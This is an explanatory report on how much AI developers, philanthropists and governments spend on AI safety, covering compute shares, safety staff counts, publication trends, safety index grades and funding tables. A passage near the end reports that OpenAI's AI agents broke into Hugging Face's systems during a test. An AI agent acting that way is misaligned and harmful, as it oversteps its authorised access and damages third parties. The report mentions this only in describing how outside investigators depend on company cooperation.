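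The method is better suited to limiting capabilities research than to measuring safety research. Suppose a company wrongly reports 2% of its compute as "other research" instead of capabilities. In the invented example, the reported capabilities share falls from 64% to 62%, which hardly matters, but the reported share for other research rises from 4% to 6%, which overstates it by 50%.

Westover and Sheffield, who propose their own definition of capabilities work, treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on capabilities, but safety research consists largely of such activities. Dean and Larsen believe that more auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% for other research.

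The random sample of projects would help with this, because a reader could judge from 30 descriptions whether the research was really about safety or was, for example, harmless product development. The sample favours projects that use the most compute, so a company that moved one very large capabilities project into the category would probably have to describe it.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires of large AI developers, and later moving to financial reports. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

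The second half of their proposal is to move compute away from capabilities research. In another invented example, capabilities work, including customer conversations later used for training, falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Serving customers grows to 51%, while misuse filters and other research each grow to 11%. Other research would then make up 37% of research compute (11 ÷ 30), without a rule requiring companies to spend more on safety. The increase comes from assuming that companies would put some of the freed compute into safety research, though they could use all of it to serve more customers.

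## Safety staff and safety publications at AI companies

Much safety research needs people more than chips, so staff numbers may measure a company's safety effort better than compute does. None of the large frontier developers publishes how many people it employs to work on safety. Outsiders have tried to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. They have also counted safety publications and graded the companies' safety practices.

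### The Glass.ai headcount

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4% of their workforce.

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the companies for their own numbers. When they declined, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work, according to the column as republished by Mint. This definition is much wider than safety research because it includes security and protecting users' mental health as well as alignment.

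The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 safety staff. The other three companies had 254 between them. The column does not give Anthropic's total staff, and its safety share depends heavily on that number. If Anthropic had 2,000 employees, 6% of them worked on safety, compared with 2.8% at the other three companies. If it had 4,000, the shares were 3% at Anthropic and 3.6% at the others.

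The count could be too low because public profiles often give little detail about what someone does. Many researchers at these companies are listed only as "members of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to correct for this by including people with generic titles who might work on safety. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Some of these fellows and bounty participants are probably not among the 11,000 employees, which would make the safety share look too high.

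OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing AI risks. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, because an engineer on a product team may spend all day building safeguards without having "safety" in their title. But safety staff would still be a small share of the four companies' employees unless Glass.ai missed most of them. For them to make up 10%, there would have to be at least 1,100, about three times as many as Glass.ai found.

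The share of researchers working on safety is probably higher than 3.4%, because the 11,000 employees include sales, legal and office staff. If half of the employees were researchers and engineers, including all the safety staff, the share would be 6.8%.

A small safety team can still do important work, so headcount is a poor measure of results. Olson points out that the 84-page "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave had one main author. Olson takes this as a sign of low investment, but the document influences the training of every Claude model. Olson also notes that about a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

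If each of the 373 people costs $1 million a year, including shares, the total is roughly $370 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone could pay roughly $80 billion for compute in 2026, more than 200 times as much. Even if the true headcount were three times as large, safety staff would cost less than 1.5% of that compute bill.

### Growth since 2023

There appears to be no comparable count for 2023 and no later count that uses the same method, so the growth of safety staff is unknown, though total staff numbers give some idea of it.

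Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770 late in the year, according to The Information. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March 2026. Unless many of them were outsiders, the company had more safety staff then than it had employees at the start of 2023. Its safety staff must have grown, but their share of all employees could still have fallen. For example, if 60 of Anthropic's 300 employees worked on safety in late 2023, the share was 20%, and it would have fallen by March 2026 if the company had more than about 600 employees.

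OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly since late 2023, when they had 1,070 employees between them. In March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 7,000 employees, based on the four-company total minus DeepMind's 4,000 or so. OpenAI and Anthropic may have grown up to about sixfold, depending on the size of xAI. Their safety teams would have had to grow just as fast to keep the same share of staff.

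Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had also lost many of its researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. About 25 people remained on its Superalignment team in May 2024, but that number is not a baseline for safety staff across the company because other OpenAI teams also worked on safety.

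The companies could easily provide a better count. In its survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked them to list their technical safety teams and the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers on each. It told them to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish research on future risks from work on the safety of current products.

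Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number of staff, reporting "10+" people working on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and automated alignment research. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes. If the companies answered this question every year, outsiders could track growth in safety staff without searching LinkedIn, although the survey would still miss people who do safety work on other teams.

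### What OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind publish

Publication records go back further than headcounts, so they can show a trend. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of OpenAI and Anthropic blog posts and of papers in Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke then used a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else.

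Finke rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to the results for each company, to estimate how safety's share of its publications changed over time. The trends differed from the companies' reputations:

| Company | Period | Items | Average per year | Trend in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016–2025 | 59 | 6 | Up |
| Anthropic | 2021–2025 | 86 | 17 | Down |
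| Google DeepMind | 2023–2025 | 233 | 78 | Slightly up |

The samples are small, especially for OpenAI. If half of a company's publications are about safety, chance alone gives the share for one year a 90% margin of error of roughly

1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of items that year. That is 34 percentage points for OpenAI's average of six posts a year, 20 points for Anthropic and 9 for DeepMind. Finke's curves are more precise than this because they combine several years, but the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies still overlap or nearly overlap.

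*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* left out many of Anthropic's safety posts, which could explain part or all of the decline it reported at the company. Finke called the decline "very robust", but a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes a lot of alignment research only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed to add the site in a later version. OpenAI started its own alignment blog in December 2025, so a future count that covered only its main blog could show a false decline.

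DeepMind's work on scientific applications of AI also skews the comparison. Another reader noted that frontier developers keep secret most of their research on making language models more capable, but readily publish scientific applications. DeepMind does much more of that scientific work than the other two, which lowers safety's share of its publications even if its language-model researchers spend just as much time on safety.

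Secrecy also makes the published share a bad guide to how a company divides its research. Suppose a company runs 100 equally expensive projects, six on safety and 94 on capabilities. It publishes all of the safety work and 5% of the capabilities work:

safety share of publications = 6 ÷ (6 + 0.05 × 94) = 56%

If the company then starts publishing 10% of its capabilities work, the safety share of its publications drops to 39%, even though it does as much safety research as before. Finke suggests that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, whose product teams have become more vocal.

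Publications also differ in cost. One blog post may describe a few weeks' work by two people and another a year of experiments on thousands of chips, but Finke's method gives them equal weight. Finke proposes counting research papers instead and weighting them by the number of authors. This would measure effort better but still leave out everything the companies keep secret.

### Safety's share of all AI research

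Safety makes up about 3% of published AI research worldwide, on data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. Its latest figures cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The 11,829 safety articles with an American author were 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO also lists 459,932 articles on AI in general with a Chinese author, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million:

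56,000 ÷ 1,840,000 = 3.0%

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* defines safety very broadly, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Alignment and interpretability research as frontier developers understand it would be a smaller share.

A machine-learning model picks out the safety articles, and it makes mistakes. Because safety is a small part of AI research, even a low error rate can distort the count. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of all other AI articles as safety, that would add about 18,000 articles, almost a third of the estimated total for safety.

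Earlier versions of the data put safety's share at about 2%, both for 2017 to 2022 and for 2018 to 2023, the period covered by ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The share now appears to be half again as large, but this may not reflect real growth because ETO has since changed its database, including how it classifies research fields and records authors' employers, as ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains.

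The American figures show how much difference such changes can make. The older data had about 13,500 safety articles with American authors (30% of 45,000). The new data has only 11,829, though the number should have risen because the new data drops 2018 and adds 2024, when researchers were publishing far more.

Growth rates within the latest data avoid this problem, and they suggest that safety's share of AI research is rising. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of American safety articles grew 66%, compared with 35% for all AI articles. In China the figures were 365% and 119%. These rates imply that safety's share of published AI research rose by almost a quarter in the United States and doubled in China. Safety research also grew faster than AI research as a whole in the seven other countries for which ETO's top-ten lists give both growth rates.

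Large cloud companies publish a higher proportion of safety research than the world as a whole:

| 2019–2024 | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| World | about 56,000 | about 1.84 million | about 3% |

These shares have the same weakness as the blog counts, because ETO covers only publicly released research. OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish much of their safety work on their own websites, are not among the ten companies with the most safety articles, even though the tenth, China's Baidu, has only 76.

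The four companies in the table contributed to at most 2% of the world's safety articles. The growth in published safety research therefore comes mostly from universities, and it could have happened without any increase in companies' safety spending.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of companies' safety practices. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems), governance, and information sharing.

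Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
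|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

These grades are expert judgements of companies' conduct, and none of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget or number of staff. Companies can earn credit on many of them for things that cost little, such as having a clear whistleblowing policy or publishing the standing instructions given to a model. The reviewers also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening promises to halt development, which is not directly connected to their safety spending.

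Two indicators come closer to measuring effort. One covers the safety research a company publishes, and the other covers its support for outside researchers through funding, mentoring and access to models. Both fall under existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

Even a huge increase in safety research would barely affect a company's overall grade. Research is one of four indicators in existential safety, which is one of six areas. If reviewers weighted all four indicators equally, research would account for 1/24 of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on research would gain 0.17 points (4 ÷ 24), about half the gap between a C and a C+.

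A company's grade can also change even if its safety effort stays the same. This edition added indicators for military work and major safety incidents, and the panel gained a new member, so OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is not evidence that it cut its safety work. xAI's fall to an F is a little more informative, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. But this was also the first time xAI did not return the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure.

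## Government and philanthropic money for AI safety

Outside the companies, most of the money for AI safety comes from philanthropists, and governments spend much less. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplies more than half of the known total, mainly with money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

AI safety money outside the companies, in millions of dollars:

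| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 | Commitments, including multi-year grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | under 30 | over 60 | about 350 | Money it directed to grantees |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | 0 | about 250 | Grants paid in 2024, outside estimate for 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | 30 | 100 | Estimate for 2025, plan for 2026 |
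| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 35 | 20–40 | Grants in 2025, plan for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | 10 | 20 | Grant programme, estimate for 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | 89 | 81 | Planned budget, years from April |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 10 | 10 | 10 | Budget, years to September |
| Total | – | about 585 | about 1,840 | |

Coefficient's figures are self-reported, and the two governments' figures come from budget plans and congressional funding. Most of the other figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses. British amounts are converted at $1.34 to the pound, the October 2026 rate implied by *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

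A comparable total can't be calculated for 2023, because Coefficient's series starts in 2024 and Britain set up its institute only in late 2023. DSIT's *Response* (2024), a freedom-of-information reply from Britain's science department, reports that the department spent £27.7 million on the two-day AI Safety Summit in November 2023, almost half the institute's planned budget for 2026/27.

### Government institutes

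The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before companies release them. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing work. The department warns that its actual spending may differ from these plans.

The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but gave no time period. If the money is spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year in total, about 50% more than in 2025/26. The table does not include this money.

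The institute's £120 million was part of a package for "AI security" worth at least £415 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The other 71% goes to biosecurity and cyber defence, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. These projects protect the country from dangers including AI misuse, but they do little to make AI models safer.

The institute also funds outside researchers. It launched a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, an earlier programme had £8.5 million for "systemic safety", the safety of the systems and institutions in which people use AI. The largest of these schemes is the Alignment Project, an international fund worth more than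 £27 million. The table doesn't list these schemes separately because the institute presumably pays its share from its own budget.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, and received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set aside $55 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, so counting the whole amount as safety money would overstate CAISI's funding more than fivefold.

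Even the $10 million is a maximum, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000". NIST's budget office gives CAISI's current funding as $11 million, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when that fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), so the increase was still a request.

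A separate bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. When both budgets are converted to the same currency, the funding ratio is between seven and nine. The lower figure may come from dividing the British budget in pounds by CAISI's budget in dollars without converting, which gives about six.

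More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. By November the center still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center still tests models, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so the public learns little from them.

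### Coefficient Giving and the other philanthropists

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants have grown quickly. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

A few very large grants account for much of this. Coefficient approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their developers. Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three years.

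The table counts such grants in full in the year Coefficient commits the money, although the recipients spend it later. As an illustration, suppose every grant lasts two years and Coefficient pays half of it each year:

payments in 2025 = (168 + 351) ÷ 2 = $260 million

payments in 2026 = (351 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = $676 million

On that assumption, grantees would receive about a third less in 2026 than the $1 billion in the table. Payments would still have grown 2.6-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for commitments.

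The amount of safety research may be growing more slowly than the funding for it. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for bigger compute budgets and higher salaries, so that they can compete with AI companies for staff. Some of the extra money therefore goes to higher pay for people who would have worked on safety anyway. Coefficient also thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and describes its own shortage of staff as the main limit on its grantmaking.

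*AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, based on public grant lists, while Coefficient reports $351 million. The lists cover two funds, one of which supports work on other global risks as well as AI. The higher figure may also include policy grants that Coefficient leaves out of its technical total.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, so it directs more money than it owns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who wants both technical research and limits on AI development. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, made 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, but its wider AI programme also pays for research that makes AI more capable.

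Some money could appear twice in these figures. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started making its own grants in 2026. According to the bulletin, such overlaps do not change the overall picture much. They would matter more in a table that included every small fund.

### OpenAI's grants and the industry's fund

OpenAI gives money through both the company and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit paid out $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Two of its grants were clearly for AI safety: $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research related to Superalignment, and $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute.

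The second grant appears to have gone to the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. The fund pays for research outside the companies, and the Meridian Institute administered it until the institute closed. The table includes OpenAI's $1 million but omits other companies' contributions.

In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the UK institute will keep choosing the projects without OpenAI's influence. The contribution is about a fifth of the fund and equals roughly 80 minutes of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

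The OpenAI Foundation's plans are far larger, but safety is only one of its causes. It pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" in October 2025 without giving a time frame, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to pay out. AI resilience includes model safety, protecting young users, and preparing for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats.

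Much of the 2026 money has gone to purposes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. The $250 million in the table is the bulletin's guess at the amount for AI safety. A strict definition of safety would probably give a lower figure.

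### Pledges that are not yet budgets

The table of yearly funding leaves out several large promises, or counts only part of them:

| Promise | Amount | Why the table does not count it in full |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | No time frame, and mostly for other causes or not yet allocated |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion | Depends on the share price, and they may choose other causes |
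| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion for cyberdefence | Tools, training and technical help for essential services |
| UK government, October 2026 | £120 million ($161 million) | No years given |

The estimate for Anthropic's co-founders comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which used the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. OpenAI's offer, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), is closer to product support than to a research grant.

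Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Coefficient is already expanding its grants partly so that safety organisations will be large enough to use such money if it comes.

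Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices, so a fall in AI shares could cut the budgets of the outside organisations that check AI models. Some of the donors would also have a conflict of interest, as founders and employees of the companies under scrutiny, though nobody yet knows how much control they would want over their grants.

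### How fast the money has grown

The total in the table grew 3.1-fold from 2025 to 2026. The real increase was probably smaller, because a third of the 2026 total comes from rough estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The bulletin calculated Longview's figure by doubling the $177 million that Longview moved in the first half of the year.

A more cautious count, which leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and includes only Longview's first half, puts the 2026 total at about $1.42 billion, 2.4 times the 2025 total. The combined total for Coefficient and the two government institutes also grew 2.4-fold, from $450 million to $1.09 billion.

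| Growth | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2.1× | at least 2.8× |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | 0.9× |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Whole table | – | 3.1× |
| Whole table, cautious count | – | 2.4× |

Growth before 2025 is less certain. The four funders with figures for 2024 provided about $210 million that year and $420 million in 2025, but most of the money in both years came from Coefficient.

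Almost all the growth is therefore philanthropic. Governments' share of the table's total fell from 17% in 2025 to 5% in 2026, or 6% on the cautious count. Britain's extra £120 million will raise government spending in later years, but even $54 million a year would be small compared with Coefficient's increase in 2026.

These totals leave out the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, and the safety institutes of countries such as Canada and Japan. They also leave out ordinary research grants and university salaries, which presumably pay for much of the safety research that universities publish. Including this public funding would raise the total and the government share, and would probably lower the growth rate unless those budgets also more than doubled in 2026.

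### What outside evaluators get from the companies

An outside evaluator needs staff, compute and access to the models it tests. Funding figures cover the staff and any compute the evaluator buys, but not the model access or any compute that AI companies provide.

Alignment Project grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI paid roughly $14,600 a year for each H100-equivalent in 2025. At that price, a £1 million grant would rent about 90 for a year, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Researchers can do useful work on small models with 90 chips, but they cannot repeat a frontier training run. The Alignment Project may also give grantees access to compute, which the grant amounts would not include.

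Companies can also provide free use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, more than three times the AI Security Institute's planned budget for 2026/27. If the credits are valued at normal prices, supplying £200 million of them would cost about £30 million at Anthropic's gross margin in early 2026, or about £134 million at OpenAI's 2025 margin. Counting the credits as £200 million of safety funding would therefore exaggerate what the companies gave up, unless they had paying customers waiting for the same capacity.

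Funding does not give evaluators all the access they need. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can let evaluators test a model before release, switch off its misuse filters or study its internal workings. Evaluators investigating an accident also need the company's records. Outsiders can do most of this on rented chips if a model's weights are freely downloadable, but the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models.

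Philanthropists fund Redwood, but it also needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Stan reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood depended on that invitation and presumably on OpenAI's internal records, and a larger grant would not have given it the right to investigate if OpenAI had refused.

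No AI company has a legal duty to act on advice from CAISI, the US government's evaluator, and the British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. Still, the British institute seems to make good use of the access it gets. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had discovered, but none that CAISI had. The institute's larger budget probably helped, but CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies did not list.

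## Whether safety spending has kept pace, and what share it should have

Philanthropic and government funding for AI safety has grown faster than the cloud companies' capital spending, but more slowly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute. Outsiders do not know whether AI developers' own safety spending has kept pace, because no developer has published figures for two comparable periods.

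### Growth rates side by side

| Growth from one year to the next | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four largest companies | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7–1.8× | Measured, with company guidance for 2026 |
| World stock of AI chips | about 3.3× | about 3× | about 2.6× | Estimated, with a projection for 2026 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | 3.7× | 4.4× | unknown | Estimated from disclosed power |
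| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills | unknown | 2.6× | about 3.3× | Reported and filed, partly planned for 2026 |
| OpenAI's research compute, in dollars | unknown | 1.5–1.65× | unknown | Estimated |
| Anthropic's research compute, in dollars | unknown | unknown | 4.9× (first halves) | Estimated from its accounts |
| Safety compute at any developer | unknown | unknown | unknown | One week's share at Anthropic |
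| Safety staff at developers | unknown | unknown | unknown | One outside count |
| Safety money from outside the developers | unknown | 2.0× | 2.4–3.1× | Estimated, mostly from one funder's figures |

Mreža reported the first figure for chips, which is the average growth rate since 2022. The last one follows from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the stock to 20 million. At that growth rate, they would buy about 33 million more in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million.

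The growth in OpenAI's capacity comes from the chip estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Growth in dollars can't be compared directly with growth in chips, because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A safety organisation that doubles its compute spending in a year can rent about 2.6 times as much compute.

Safety spending may soon be able to keep pace with capital spending more easily, because analysts expect capital spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts' forecasts rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. But analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose by half between January and July, so a forecast of flat spending from 2027 deserves little confidence.

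### The fivefold test for Anthropic

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on research compute grew 4.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion. The increase could have been from 4.5-fold to 5.5-fold, depending on what it cost to provide free access to Claude in each period.

Safety compute had to grow by the same factor to keep its share. It came to roughly $0.36 billion in the first half of 2026, so whether the share rose or fell depends on the amount a year earlier:

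| If safety's share in the first half of 2025 was | Safety compute was | Growth to $0.36 billion | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $36 million | 9.9× | Doubled |
| 6% | $72 million | 4.9× | None |
| 10% | $120 million | 3.0× | Fell by two-fifths |
| 12% | $144 million | 2.5× | Halved |

Anthropic has published no earlier figure for safety's share of its compute, so it is unknown whether safety has kept pace. If its safety compute had tripled in a year while its total compute grew fivefold, a 10% share would have fallen to 6%.

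According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic may find it hard to work out the 2025 share now, because even the July measurement relied on best-effort labels. The first like-for-like comparison could come in July 2027, if Anthropic repeats the measurement.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of what keeping pace would have required:

growth in safety compute = growth in safety staff × growth in compute per safety worker

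The combined workforce of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at most about sixfold between late 2023 and March 2026, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. If Anthropic's safety staff grew that fast, each member needed a little over twice as much compute as the year before, which is plausible because researchers now run many AI agents at once. If the staff grew by only half in the year, each member needed more than three times as much.

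The growth of research by AI agents is weak evidence that safety's share rose during 2026. Soni reported that Claude led 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in March and 26% in August. In July, safety apparently took 12% of the compute for AI-run research. If AI-run research used a quarter of the total, safety would have taken about 4% of the compute for other research. If safety's shares of AI-run and other research had both stayed the same since March, when agents did very little of the research, its overall share would have risen from about 4% to 6%. But safety teams may have handed their existing work to agents sooner than other teams did, in which case the overall share need not have changed.

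The share of OpenAI's compute devoted to safety seems more likely to have fallen than risen between 2023 and 2025. The company's computing capacity grew about 16-fold over that period, while its safety pledge stayed fixed and it disbanded the Superalignment team. To keep even the 1% to 2% share that the team reportedly received, OpenAI's other alignment teams would have needed about 16 times as much compute by the end of 2025. No public information shows whether they got it.

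### How the choice of total changes the answer

Anthropic's estimated $0.36 billion of safety compute looks large or tiny depending on the total. The growth that safety needed to keep its share varies just as widely:

| Total | First half of 2026 | Safety compute as a share | Growth needed to keep the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute | $5.93 billion | 6% | 4.9× |
| All of Anthropic's compute | $8.95 billion | 4.0% | 3.8× |
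| Anthropic's revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% | 14× |
| Capital spending, four largest companies | $305 billion | 0.12% | about 1.8× |

The growth rate for capital spending covers only the second quarter. A threefold rise in safety compute would have been well above that rate but below the other three growth rates.

Whether safety funding from outside the developers is catching up also depends on which spending it is compared with. Between 2025 and 2026, it rose from 0.14% to between 0.19% and 0.25% of the four companies' capital spending, but fell from 2.5% to between 1.8% and 2.3% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute bills.

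Capital spending is the least fair comparison for a developer's safety work, because it pays for many chips that no safety team could have used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Revenue is also a poor comparison. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold partly because customers were competing for scarce capacity, but its models did not become 14 times harder to make safe as a result.

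Research compute remains the fairest total for safety research, though not for misuse filters, which belong with the compute for serving customers.

The share of research compute used for safety also leaves out staff. Glass.ai found that safety staff made up at most 3.4% of the workforce at four developers, but that share falls whenever a company hires sales or legal staff. The share of research staff who work on safety would avoid this problem, and together with the compute share it would give a reasonable picture of a developer's safety effort. No frontier developer publishes both.

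### The proposal for a third

Even if safety's share of spending held constant, it could be far too small. Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Anthropic appears to spend far less than a third of its research and development budget on safety. Research and development cost about $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so a third would have been $3.2 billion. Safety compute of $0.36 billion, plus 119 staff at an assumed $1 million a year each, comes to about $0.42 billion, or 4% of the budget. Tripling the number of staff would raise this to less than 6%. Security, misuse filters and work on ethical use would add more, but they would have to cost several times as much as the safety research to bring the total to a third.

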